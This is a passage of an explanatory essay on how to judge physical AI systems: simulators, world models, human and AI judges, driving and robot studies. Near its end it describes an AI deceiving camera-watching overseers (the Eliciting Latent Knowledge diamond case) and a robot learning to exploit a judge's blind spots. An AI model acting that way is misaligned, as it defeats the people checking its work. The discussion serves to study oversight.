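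Disagreement between two systems proves that at least one is wrong only when the question has a single right answer. Two systems can move differently and both behave acceptably, so someone still has to decide whether either behaviour was unacceptable. Differential testing, which compares the systems' behaviour, is therefore useful for choosing which runs people should examine.

A third system can break a tie, but the majority can still be wrong. On the two tests that eight of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed, about 20% of random groups of three programs would have included at least two that failed. In traffic, the one car that behaves differently from the others may be braking because only it has detected a pedestrian.

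Agreement between the two systems makes an error less likely, but how much less depends on how many failures they share. In the example, where half of the failures are shared, agreement reduces the chance that the first system is wrong from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. If the failures were independent, the chance would fall to about 1 in a million.

To find out which figure is closer to the truth, testers have to check some of the agreements with another oracle, such as a person or a measurement of the outcome. This takes a lot of work when failures are rare. In the example, 500 of the 999,000 agreements are false passes, so testers who check 1,000 agreements at random have only about a 39% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 6,000. They could find shared mistakes sooner by focusing on situations likely to be difficult for both systems, but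 they could not then use the results to tell how often agreement is wrong overall.

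## Can a simulator stand in for the world?

A simulator can replace the world in many comparisons of systems on common tasks, but it gives poor estimates of how often they cause harm. It makes differential testing easier because it can present two driving systems with exactly the same traffic, which never happens on a real street. However, the tester then also has to trust the simulator, which is another program and usually has no oracle of its own.

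### What a tester gains and has to assume

A simulator provides the reliable reset that Barr and colleagues' definitions require, because the tester can return every simulated car, person and object to its starting position. It also stores exact positions, which a goal check can read directly. Simulated crashes hurt nobody. Testers can therefore run thousands of dangerous situations in a closed loop.

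*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of driving simulator. A digital twin copies one particular vehicle and can take up to five years to develop. A general-purpose simulator does not represent any specific vehicle and costs much less, so smaller companies that test for carmakers tend to use one.

With either kind, the verdict depends on the numbers in the simulator. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 50 km/h with a person standing 15 m ahead. With the friction coefficient set to 0.8, roughly that of a dry road, the car stops after about 12 m and passes the test. At 0.4, as on some wet roads, it needs about 25 m to stop, so it hits the person and fails. The collision check works correctly both times, but a tester who has entered the wrong friction gets the wrong verdict.

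When a test gives a surprising result, the tester also has to find out whether the driving software or the simulator caused it. *Metamorphic Relations for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems and Simulation Platforms* (Iqbal, 2024) reports faults in both, which the vendors confirmed. *Enhancing autonomous driving simulations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) points out that many studies test driving software in simulation but few check whether the simulated data are valid.

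### Faults in a driving simulator

One way to check a simulator without knowing the right output is to apply metamorphic relations to it. Zhang (2025), in *Validating Autonomous Driving*, did this with version 0.9.13 of CARLA and the program that runs its scenarios, and found four faults:

- **Overlapping vehicles.** According to its documentation, CARLA does not create a vehicle where it would collide with another. In one position it did so anyway, although it refused when Zhang turned the new vehicle by one degree.
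- **Running a red light.** When CARLA's autopilot started at certain distances from a junction, the car slowed to 6 km/h at the stop line and then accelerated through the red light. When it started closer, it stopped correctly. The autopilot ignored a red light once the car had slightly crossed the line.
- **A faulty speed check.** One of the built-in checks should fail a run if the car's highest speed exceeds a limit. It compared the limit with the current speed instead, so a car that had driven too fast and then slowed down passed.
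- **A late cyclist.** A cyclist should have started crossing the road when the car came within a set distance. In some repeated runs, the cyclist started one or two seconds late, and the car hit him.

The speed check is an oracle, and it gave false passes. Zhang discovered this only after replacing the autopilot with a fixed sequence of commands, because the autopilot never drove fast enough to exceed the limit. The late cyclist could cause a false failure, since a collision check would treat a delay in the simulator as the car's fault.

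Zhang also tested a simulator at the Chinese carmaker NIO together with the company's driving software. Of 31 metamorphic relations, 12 revealed faults, all of them in the simulator. In one case, the car failed to stop in time for a pedestrian, but the simulator's report showed no collision. The driving software may still have had faults. Zhang suggests that the developers prioritized problems found on real roads, partly because earlier false alarms had made them trust the simulator less.

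### Different results from the same test

Simulators should repeat a run exactly, but many do not. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant differences between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. Such differences can make a test what software testers call flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed anything.

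Estimates of how common flaky driving tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on how a failure was defined. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a third of the driving scenarios that Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran in CARLA for *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025) were potentially flaky. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examined two simulators in five set-ups and concluded that flaky tests were common and could significantly change the results of automated testing.

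The causes are mostly technical. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several for a small mobile robot, including the physics engine, rounding in calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, and communication delays between programs. For example, a busy computer may deliver a camera image slightly late, so the robot turns slightly later.

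Testers can repeat each test, but this takes time. If a test fails in 20% of runs, there is still a 33% chance that five independent runs will all pass. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests instead. This makes the remaining results more consistent, but it may remove the borderline situations in which a small difference separates a near miss from a collision.

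Inconsistency does not make a simulator more realistic, even though real streets also vary, because a delay in a computer has little to do with why a real cyclist hesitates. If a car hits the simulated cyclist in 20% of runs, it would not necessarily hit a real one 20% of the time.

### One test in two simulators

A simulator can give the same wrong result every time, so testers sometimes run the same test in another one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives an example in which a neural network had to keep a car in its lane on a 70 m road with three curves. The car stayed in its lane in the simulator Udacity but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

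Biagiola and colleagues tested whether two such simulators, which they call "digital siblings", could together predict failures better than either one alone. They generated 10,260 roads in BeamNG and Udacity for three lane-keeping networks, and ran each simulator's roads in the other. They then grouped the roads by features such as the number of curves and the angle of the sharpest curve, and calculated how often the car left its lane in each group. They combined the simulators by multiplying the two failure rates.

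They used a third simulator, a digital twin of a small electric car built at 1:16 scale, as their standard of truth. The table shows how strongly the failure rates correlated with those on the twin. A correlation of 1 means the rates rose and fell together exactly, and 0 means they had no linear relationship.

| Network | Images it received | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | Simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
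| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2 | Altered to look real | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Altered to look real | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Altered to look real | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combination did best in four of the six cases, but the correlations were moderate. The combined rates account for about half of the variation on the twin where the correlation is 0.71, and about a fifth where it is 0.45. The lower correlations may be partly due to a lack of failures to predict. In a preliminary test on the twin, the networks given realistic images completed 95% of the roads on average, compared with 69% for the others.

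Multiplying the rates can also hide a real fault. On one group of roads, the car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so the combined rate was zero. That matched the twin, where the car did not fail either, but it would have been wrong if Udacity had been the accurate simulator. The method suits a developer with little test-track time who wants to avoid false alarms, but someone who has to approve a car has reason to investigate a failure in either simulator.

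Sorokin and colleagues ran each test in several simulators during the search and prioritized roads on which the car failed in all of them. They counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in the other simulators. On average, 70% of the failures found this way were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in a single simulator. More than half of the failures found in a single simulator may therefore have been specific to that simulator.

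Neither study compared its failures with those of a full-size car on a road. An earlier study found that the networks' steering of the small car and its twin was statistically indistinguishable, but the two could steer alike on average and still leave the road in different places. Simulators can also share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, so a car may pass in all of them and fail in reality.

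A simulator may also be accurate in one respect and not in another. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compares tests of a small vehicle in simulation, in the real world, and in two setups that mix real and simulated parts. It separates differences in how the vehicle carries out commands, what its sensors detect, and how it behaves as a result. Testers who measure these differences separately can tell which part of the simulator to correct.

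### How well simulated success predicts real success

Researchers have compared simulation with reality more directly for robot arms, because they can repeat a task, such as picking up a can, many times. They mostly want to compare policies, the programs or neural networks that choose a robot's movements.

The reference point is SimplerEnv, a simulator that recreates the scenes of two real robot set-ups. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) describes it and uses two measures of agreement between simulated and real results. The Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking errors are. For each policy, a tester finds the policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it and notes the largest real difference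 in success rate among those pairs, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these values across all policies.

Suppose that three policies have the success rates in this table:

| | Real robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Policy 2 | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Policy 3 | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.067 |
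| Average error | | 20 points | 6.7 points |

Simulator A has perfect scores on both measures of agreement, but its success rates are three times as far from the real ones as simulator B's. Simulator A is therefore better for choosing a policy, and simulator B for estimating how often a policy fails.

SimplerEnv ranked all the policies correctly on all but one task from BridgeData V2, one of the two set-ups. Visual differences between the simulator and reality affected some policies more than others, which lowered the agreement between simulated and real results. Later researchers often rely on this result for policies outside the comparison. *E-TTS* (2026), for example, uses SimplerEnv to test newer methods and cites its high correlation with real-robot results.

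### Learned world models

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced the programmed simulator with a learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings. Given a camera image and a robot's intended movements, the model generates a video of what would happen. Nobody has to program the physics or build the scene by hand. But a video doesn't provide the exact positions that a goal check needs, so a person or an AI model has to judge whether the robot succeeded.

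In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model reproduced robot arm movements well and preserved the relative ranking of policies. However, it had difficulty generating realistic interactions between the robot and objects, which is where most damage would occur.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports one of the closest matches between a world model's predictions and real robots' results. The researchers tested six policies in 90 matched sessions each. They gave the world model the first observation and the list of movements from each session, and GPT-5 judged the videos it generated. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the MMRV was 0.002.

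The correlation is based on only six points, one for each policy. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.998, so the ranking is probably good but the exact correlation is uncertain. The list of movements was also fixed, so the policies did not have to react to the generated images. As in open-loop testing, flaws in the images could not confuse a policy.

Two other studies report high agreement, but with a programmed simulator instead of real robots. *RoboScape* (2025) saved one policy at different stages of its training, ran it 100 times in each environment on a simple lifting task, and found a correlation of 0.953. Versions of a policy from early and late in training usually differ a lot, so they are easier to rank than competing finished policies.

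*DreamTrue* (2026) describes a test with 240 recorded movement sequences from four policies on three two-armed tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. Its comparison models tended to show the robot completing the task after a grasp that had failed. The line fitted to their predictions was

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087.

At an actual success rate of 90%, this gives about 91%, but at 10% it gives about 18%, which makes a very poor policy look almost twice as good as it is. These errors are false passes, and they were most frequent for the worst policies. Additional training reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. The average bias was then only 0.42 points, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. If the 240 sequences were evenly divided, each of the 24 success rates is based on only ten runs.

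The settings of a world model can also change how it ranks policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests five models on three policies and 17 tasks and compares the results with published success rates of real robots. When the models generated each video in two steps, which is faster than the ten steps also tested, some of them ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, even though OpenVLA did better on real robots.

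### From ordinary tasks to rare harm

These results are good evidence that simulators can help developers choose between policies on tasks like those tested. They are much weaker evidence that simulators can predict breakage, unusual contacts or people's reactions.

Rare events hardly affect a success rate. If a robot puts away 1,000 glasses and breaks two, a simulator in which glass never breaks could be wrong by only 0.2 percentage points on success, and the correlation between simulated and real results would barely change. Checking the simulator's breakage rate also requires real breakages. If no glass broke in 90 real sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of sessions.

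Predicting harm can also depend on parts of the simulator that ordinary tasks do not test. Whether a robot picks up a glass depends mainly on where its gripper closes, but whether the glass breaks depends on the force, the thickness of the glass and any existing cracks. According to Biagiola and colleagues, the Udacity simulator treats vehicles as rigid bodies, which cannot bend, while BeamNG builds them from points connected by springs, so they deform in a crash. Both can show whether a car stays in its lane, but only BeamNG can show a bent door. A learned world model is also unlikely to predict breakage well if its training recordings contain hardly any.

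People are even harder to simulate, because they react to what the system does. The cyclist in Zhang's scenario set off once the car came within a certain distance, whatever the car did next. A real cyclist might look at the car, notice that it isn't slowing down and wait. If a new version of the driving software makes the car approach more aggressively, real people will change their behaviour, but simulated people will do so only if someone has modelled this reaction correctly.

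The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to match familiar policies may misrank a new policy that gets into situations the earlier ones never did or exploits an error in the simulator. This is especially likely if developers train the policy in the same simulator, because training rewards whatever scores well there, including movements that would fail on a real robot.

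### Ranking systems and counting harm

Whoever approves a system needs to know how often it causes harm, and a good ranking of policies does not show this. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), another survey, says that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but are still valuable for ranking policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists three things a world model should preserve: the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risk profile. A simulator can rank policies well while getting their success rates and risk profile wrong.

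A correct ranking of robots by success rate can still put a more harmful robot first. A fast robot might complete 80% of its tasks and knock something over in one run in 100, while a slower one completes 75% and knocks something over in one run in 1,000. A simulator that predicts both success rates perfectly would rank the fast robot higher.

To estimate a rate of harm, the tester has to combine two quantities for every kind of situation:

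rate of harm = sum over situations of (how often the situation occurs × probability of harm when it does).

A simulator can at best estimate how often a system fails in a given situation. Suppose a simulated car hits 10% of the children who run into the road in front of it. If a child runs out once every 100,000 miles, the car will hit a child about once every million miles. If a child runs out once every million miles, the car will hit one about once every ten million. Simulation can't determine which frequency is right, so the frequencies have to come from records of real traffic.

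### Effects that nobody modelled

The formula also omits any situation or effect that isn't on the tester's list. A programmed simulator is the strictest case of Barr and colleagues' boundary assumption, because anything its developers left out does not exist in it. If they did not model liquids, a robot can tip over an open bottle without spilling anything.

The Cruise collision shows that the effects missing from a simulator can be specific. To reproduce the robotaxi's early stop, a simulator would have to model the friction between a person and a wheel. To reproduce the cause of the dragging, it would also need lidar data in which only a raised leg was visible, and a tester would have to think of simulating a pedestrian being thrown into the car's path.

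A world model learned from video can include effects that nobody thought of if they are visible in its recordings. But a camera does not show that a bolt is slightly loose or that a motor is overheating, and a ten-second clip does not show what happens an hour later. A second simulator does not help if it leaves out the same effect. Testers usually discover the omission only when a real machine behaves differently from the simulated one.

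## Can people judge physical behaviour, and can AI models do it for them?

People can notice problems that nobody wrote into a rule or a simulator, such as water running off the edge of a table. But they disagree about borderline cases, and they can judge only what they see. AI models can now make similar judgments at very low cost. They are fairly reliable at telling whether a robot finished a simple task, but much less reliable at judging how well it did so or whether a car drove sensibly.

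### Measurements that match people's opinions

Asking people to judge every run would take too long, so researchers look for measurements that agree with people's judgments. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) collected 126 measures from research on how well people drive and calculated how closely these measures matched people's ratings of autonomous cars.

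In a later talk, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*, Jahangirova describes how the team used mutation testing to turn the best-matching measures into oracles. In mutation testing, researchers deliberately put faults into a system and check whether the tests detect them.

If people overlook a danger, a measure chosen to match their ratings will probably miss it too. A measure can also match people's opinions of ordinary driving but still fail in an emergency. For example, people may prefer smooth steering on most roads, but a sudden swerve can be the right response to a child in the road.

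### People watching simulated drives

Many simulated driving tests fail a run only if the car leaves its lane. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, compared this check with the opinions of 50 people. They watched drives in two simulators, BeamNG and CARLA, first on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset. They saw some drives from outside the car and others from the driver's seat, with and without obstacles on the road, and rated the safety of the drives from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe).

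On average, people gave higher safety ratings to drives that passed the lane check, so the check captures part of what they care about. But it covers only lane-keeping. In one example, a car in CARLA ran a red light and still passed because it stayed in its lane.

The headset made no statistically significant difference to the ratings. This suggests that an ordinary screen may be good enough for collecting such opinions, although a study of 50 people could miss a small effect.

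Participants gave significantly higher safety ratings when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard while the software steered. People may feel safer when they have some control. Some of these drives may also really have been safer, because participants could slow the car down before a dangerous bend. We can't separate the two explanations from the ratings alone.

When the car left its lane, participants rated the drive as much less safe if there were obstacles. That is partly reasonable, since leaving the lane is more dangerous when there is something to hit. However, they rated each drive after seeing how it ended, which may have influenced them. One participant wrote that the car had driven well and left the road only at the end, "but there was no object it bumped into".

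Psychologists call this tendency outcome bias. Given the same information about a decision, people often judge it more harshly if they also know that it ended badly. Testers can reduce this bias by stopping the video before the outcome and asking what the car should do next. In the Cruise case, they could stop it while the robotaxi was speeding up towards the crosswalk. People still have to see the rest to judge whether anyone was hurt.

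Exact criteria may help people agree. The engineers who rated robot runs for Valle and colleagues used written definitions of each quality level, and they agreed much more closely than the drivers in Liang and colleagues' study, who only had to say whether a car's motion was reasonable. The tasks also differed, so the criteria may not explain all of the difference in agreement. Even judges who share a definition and agree perfectly can overlook the same problem.

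### Comparing real robots in pairs

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) organised human judging of real robots on a larger scale. Evaluators at seven universities tested seven policies on the same type of robot arm, in scenes and on tasks of their choice. In each session, a server chose two policies at random, and the evaluator ran one after the other, restoring the scene as closely as possible in between. Evaluators didn't know which policies they were running, so a policy's reputation could not affect their verdicts. They gave each run a progress score from 0 to 100, said which policy they preferred and explained why.

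A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

If A's ability is 1 higher than B's, evaluators should prefer A about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to allow for differences between tasks, because success on a task that both policies complete easily is weak evidence of which is better.

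After each of the 612 comparisons, evaluators also scored the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. Averaging the scores from all these runs gave a reference ranking. The ranking from pairwise preferences was closer to this reference than the results of a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

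The reference ranking that Atreya and colleagues call an "oracle" consists of scores from the same evaluators. Their result shows that a small number of human judgments can predict the average of many more, but not that those judgments are right. Only one evaluator judges each pair, so the comparisons also don't show how often a second person would have agreed.

A ranking of this kind cannot give a pass verdict either. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between abilities, so adding 10 to every θ leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and no value of θ marks the threshold for an acceptable policy. An evaluator can prefer a robot that breaks one cup to a robot that breaks two, even if neither is acceptable.

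Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it acted more quickly or confidently. Speed can be an advantage, but evaluators who prefer it could also favour a robot that moves too fast near people.

### VISOR: an AI model as the judge

*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could replace people as judges of robots. It used 1,032 videos of simulated runs from Valle and colleagues' 2025 study. Half showed failures and half showed successes, with the successes divided equally among high, medium and low quality.

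The judging model received frames from a video in order and the robot's instruction, and had to answer "Successful" or "Failure". In a second prompt, it received the engineers' quality criteria and had to give a rating of high, medium or low.

The researchers first tried six models on a few videos. Four open models called every video successful, so they recognised every real success but were useless as judges. The full experiment used the other two, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ten repetitions.

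In the results below, precision is the share of runs the model judged successful that really were. Recall is the share of successful runs that the model judged successful. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many failed runs the model wrongly passed.

| Judge | Task | Precision | Recall | Failed runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Move near | 0.844 | 0.251 | 5% |
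| GPT-4.1 | Pick up | 0.775 | 0.541 | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | Put in | 0.980 | 0.739 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Put on | 0.959 | 0.746 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Move near | 0.561 | 0.730 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Pick up | 0.609 | 0.836 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Put in | 0.782 | 0.651 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Put on | 0.674 | 0.869 | 42% |

GPT-4.1 was a much stricter judge than Gemini 2.5 Flash. It gave few false passes, but on the "move near" task it rejected three quarters of the successful runs. Gemini recognised more successes on three of the four tasks, but passed more than half of the failures on two of them. A tester who wants to avoid releasing a bad robot would prefer GPT-4.1, but would have to accept many false alarms.

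The precision figures also depend on the choice of videos, half of which showed successes. In the original 2025 data, only 384 of the 1,500 "pick up" runs were successful. If GPT-4.1 made errors at the same rates on all 1,500, it would correctly pass about 208 runs and wrongly pass about 175, and its precision would fall from 0.775 to about 0.54. A tester therefore needs to know roughly how often the robot succeeds before relying on a pass from such a judge.

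The judges made some surprisingly basic errors. In one video, the robot put a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can, and the judge marked the run as successful. The judges also accepted runs in which the arm almost placed the object, or moved as if doing the task but left part of it undone.

Quality was harder to judge than success. The best result was GPT-4.1's micro-F1 score of 0.483 on the "put on" task, which here means that it rated 48.3% of the videos correctly. On "move near", both models were right in only about a fifth of cases. They gave too much weight to the end of the video and often missed hesitation, vibration and slight collisions, the kinds of problem that a goal check also ignores.

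Saurabh and colleagues also measured how far the verdicts were from the truth on a scale from 0 to 5. A wrong verdict on success adds 2, and each step between failure, low, medium and high quality adds 1, so a judge that rates a failed run as high quality scores 5. The researchers describe the ratings as generally close to the true level, which is fair for GPT-4.1 on the "put in" and "put on" tasks, where the average distance was about 0.85, but not for Gemini, whose averages ranged from 1.8 to 2.5.

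### Confidence, cost and a second opinion

A judge that is sometimes wrong is still useful if it can flag its doubtful verdicts for people to check. The two models in VISOR couldn't do this well. When they judged success, GPT-4.1 gave its chosen answer an average probability of about 98% or 99%, and Gemini gave almost 100%. Their uncertainty was only weakly related to the size of the error, with correlations between about −0.02 and 0.31.

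Repeating the question did not help much here because the models gave nearly the same results each time, although repetition can make Barr and colleagues' probabilistic oracle more reliable.

The main appeal of using AI models as judges is their low cost. One verdict cost about $0.03 and took about seven seconds, so judging all 6,000 runs of the 2025 study would cost about $180 and take less than 12 hours, even one video at a time. The researchers consider people faster and more reliable for a small number of videos.

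Another suggestion is to let several models vote. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), a study of robot world models, uses a version of this idea. It reports how often three open vision-language models agreed about whether simulated robots had succeeded. The two that agreed most still reached only moderate agreement, and the researchers used their consensus. Choosing judges because they agree can select judges that make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programs sometimes did. The researchers reduced this risk by checking the main trend with measurements that did not come from a vision-language model.

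### Newer judges and real robots

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, are old by late-2026 standards. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested newer models on videos of real robots and introduced its own judge, RoboJev-27B, trained on records of 52,598 robot runs.

The table shows balanced accuracy for the first two sets of videos. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge recognised. A judge that passed everything would score 50%. The last column shows ordinary accuracy.

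| Judge | SO-101 robot arm (268 runs) | Eight other combinations of lab, robot and camera (459 runs) | Clear public videos (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% | 93.3% |

By the same measure, the two older models in VISOR scored between 58% and 86%, depending on the task. The newer models are probably better judges, but we can't tell by how much because the videos were different. On the second set of runs, the newer models' results were similar to those of the older models.

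The drop in that column matters to anyone who wants to use an AI judge somewhere new. A developer who checked GPT-6 Astra only on the SO-101 arm would expect it to misjudge about one run in 15, but on the other robots it misjudged more than one in five. Special training did not solve this problem. RoboJev-27B did much better on the SO-101 than the model it was based on, but slightly worse on the other robots. Its probabilities were also less accurate there.

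The high scores on public videos leave out the hardest cases. One person labelled 200 of these videos and could not tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded, and Chen excluded those 65 from the accuracy figures. RoboJev-27B was right about 126 of the remaining 135, so its verdict is known to be correct for only 63% of the original 200. An oracle should give no verdict on an unclear video, which Barr and colleagues' definition allows.

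Chen's study has other weaknesses. He looked at the test sets while developing his judge, and some of its training labels came from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the judge may have learned those models' mistakes. The general models received only four frames per run, while his judge received ten and sometimes extra camera views. However, his judge is cheap to run, at about $0.19 of computing time per 1,000 verdicts, excluding the cost of preparing the videos.

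Other recent results are in a similar range. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with people on 78 of 100 real-robot videos from RoboArena. The judge passed about 5 of the 50 failures and rejected about 17 of the 50 successes, so most of its errors were false rejections, which are less dangerous than passing a failure.

In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 256 videos of simulated robots and agreed with the simulator's goal checks on 81.6% of them. When it judged videos of the same runs generated by two learned world models, agreement fell to 64.5% and 66.4%. Some of the disagreements come from errors in the generated videos and others from errors by the judge, and the percentages don't separate the two.

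### Judging whether a car drove sensibly

It is usually clear whether a robot put a can in a basket, but whether a car drove reasonably depends on the situation, and general AI models have done poorly at judging it. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this at the chipmaker Nvidia in *DriveJudge*. They selected recordings in which human drivers had scored badly on written driving rules and asked people whether the driving was still reasonable. This produced 33,577 labelled two-second clips, of which 1,083 served as the test set.

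To compare judges, the researchers used a measure called AUC. Suppose that someone picks one reasonable and one unreasonable clip at random. AUC is the probability that the judge gives the reasonable clip a higher score, so guessing achieves 50%. The results were:

| Judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| Written rules | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% |
| DriveJudge (larger version) | 78.9% |

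GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing. Its accuracy at one setting was 76.7%, but a judge that passed every clip would have matched that, because 76.7% of the test clips showed reasonable driving. The written rules were at a disadvantage because the researchers had chosen clips where the rules gave human drivers low scores. Both general models are older than those Chen tested, so newer ones may do better.

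DriveJudge combines a vision-language model with written rules. The model looks at the scene and decides which rules are relevant, and ordinary programs then calculate how well the car followed them:

score = Σ (g × w × s) / Σ (g × w),

where s is the car's score on a rule, w is the rule's fixed weight and g is the relevance that the model assigns to it. Suppose that a car crosses into the opposite lane to get around roadworks. It scores 1 for avoiding collisions, 1 for making progress and 0 for keeping its lane. With equal weights, its total is 2/3 if all three rules count. If the model sets the relevance of the lane rule to 0, the total is 1.

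This division of labour works better than asking the model for a score directly. With the same kind of additional training, a smaller version of DriveJudge reached an AUC of 78.0% with the rules and 68.7% without them. A person can also see which rules the model ignored, so the verdict is easier to dispute.

But the same step can hide a serious violation. If the model wrongly sets the relevance of the collision rule to 0, a car that hits someone can still get a perfect score. The model could have learned this kind of mistake from its training data, because Sun and colleagues treated a rule as irrelevant wherever people had approved a clip that the rule scored badly, even if people were wrong to approve it. Two-second clips are too short to show many of the consequences, so the people who labelled them may have missed some dangers.

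### The A-Lab dispute

An automated judge can also be wrong about a physical result that people can keep and examine, as a dispute in chemistry shows. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, announced that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Its robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the pattern of X-rays that each product scattered. Software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target compound to decide whether the laboratory had made it.

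Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, examined the published patterns and rejected the claim that the compounds were new. They thought the software had often interpreted the patterns badly and that many of the products were probably already known. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own fixed positions, while in many known compounds, different elements share the same positions at random. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

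The critics could challenge the verdict because the researchers had published their data and experts knew how to read them. Better software could have avoided some of the errors. But if two materials give practically the same pattern, neither a chemist nor a program can use that pattern to distinguish them, so someone has to make a different kind of measurement.

### The record and the event

People and AI models that judge a recorded run see only what the sensors captured. If an acceptable and an unacceptable event produce the same record, a judge has to give both the same verdict, and either a pass or a fail will be wrong for one of them. A more intelligent judge would have the same problem, because the record doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two events apart.

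The record can be poor because it is short or incomplete. If a judge receives ten evenly spaced frames from a one-minute run, the frames are almost seven seconds apart, and an event that lasts one second has about a 15% chance of appearing in any of them. With four frames, the chance falls to 5%. Chen warns that his judge can miss a brief contact or spill in this way. Cruise's first two videos of the San Francisco collision left out the dragging.

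A complete video would fix these problems, but it still wouldn't show how hard a gripper squeezed a glass or whether the back of the glass cracked. Testers can add force sensors and more cameras but, as with the robotaxi, they have to know which effects to look for.

The problem is harder if the system being judged can affect the record. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe an extreme case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If someone steals the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the lens, the people still see what looks like the diamond. They can install more cameras, but a sufficiently capable system might deceive those too. The AI may have information that the diamond is gone, and the report is about how to train it to tell people this instead of whatever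 they would believe from the video.

A simpler version of this can happen even if the robot doesn't understand cameras. Developers can use a judge's verdicts as a reward in training, so that the robot repeats whatever the judge approves. Chen points out that the robot's control program may then exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a robot sometimes spills water behind a large bowl, where the camera can't see it. If the judge passes those runs but fails the ones where the spill is visible, training could favour spilling behind the bowl, even though nobody intended this.

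Testers can estimate how often this happens by inspecting the real scene after a random sample of runs, for example by looking behind the bowl and picking up the glass. They should do this before the robot or anyone else clears the table. Developers should not use the same inspections as a training reward, because the robot may learn to exploit what they miss as well.

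## How much can the record of real use show?

The record of real use can show how often a system causes harms that people count, such as crashes and injuries. It can serve as an oracle for the system as a whole, but not for a single action, and only after a lot of use. The record for driverless taxis is now long enough to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers, but not yet their death rate.

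### Counting outcomes instead of judging actions

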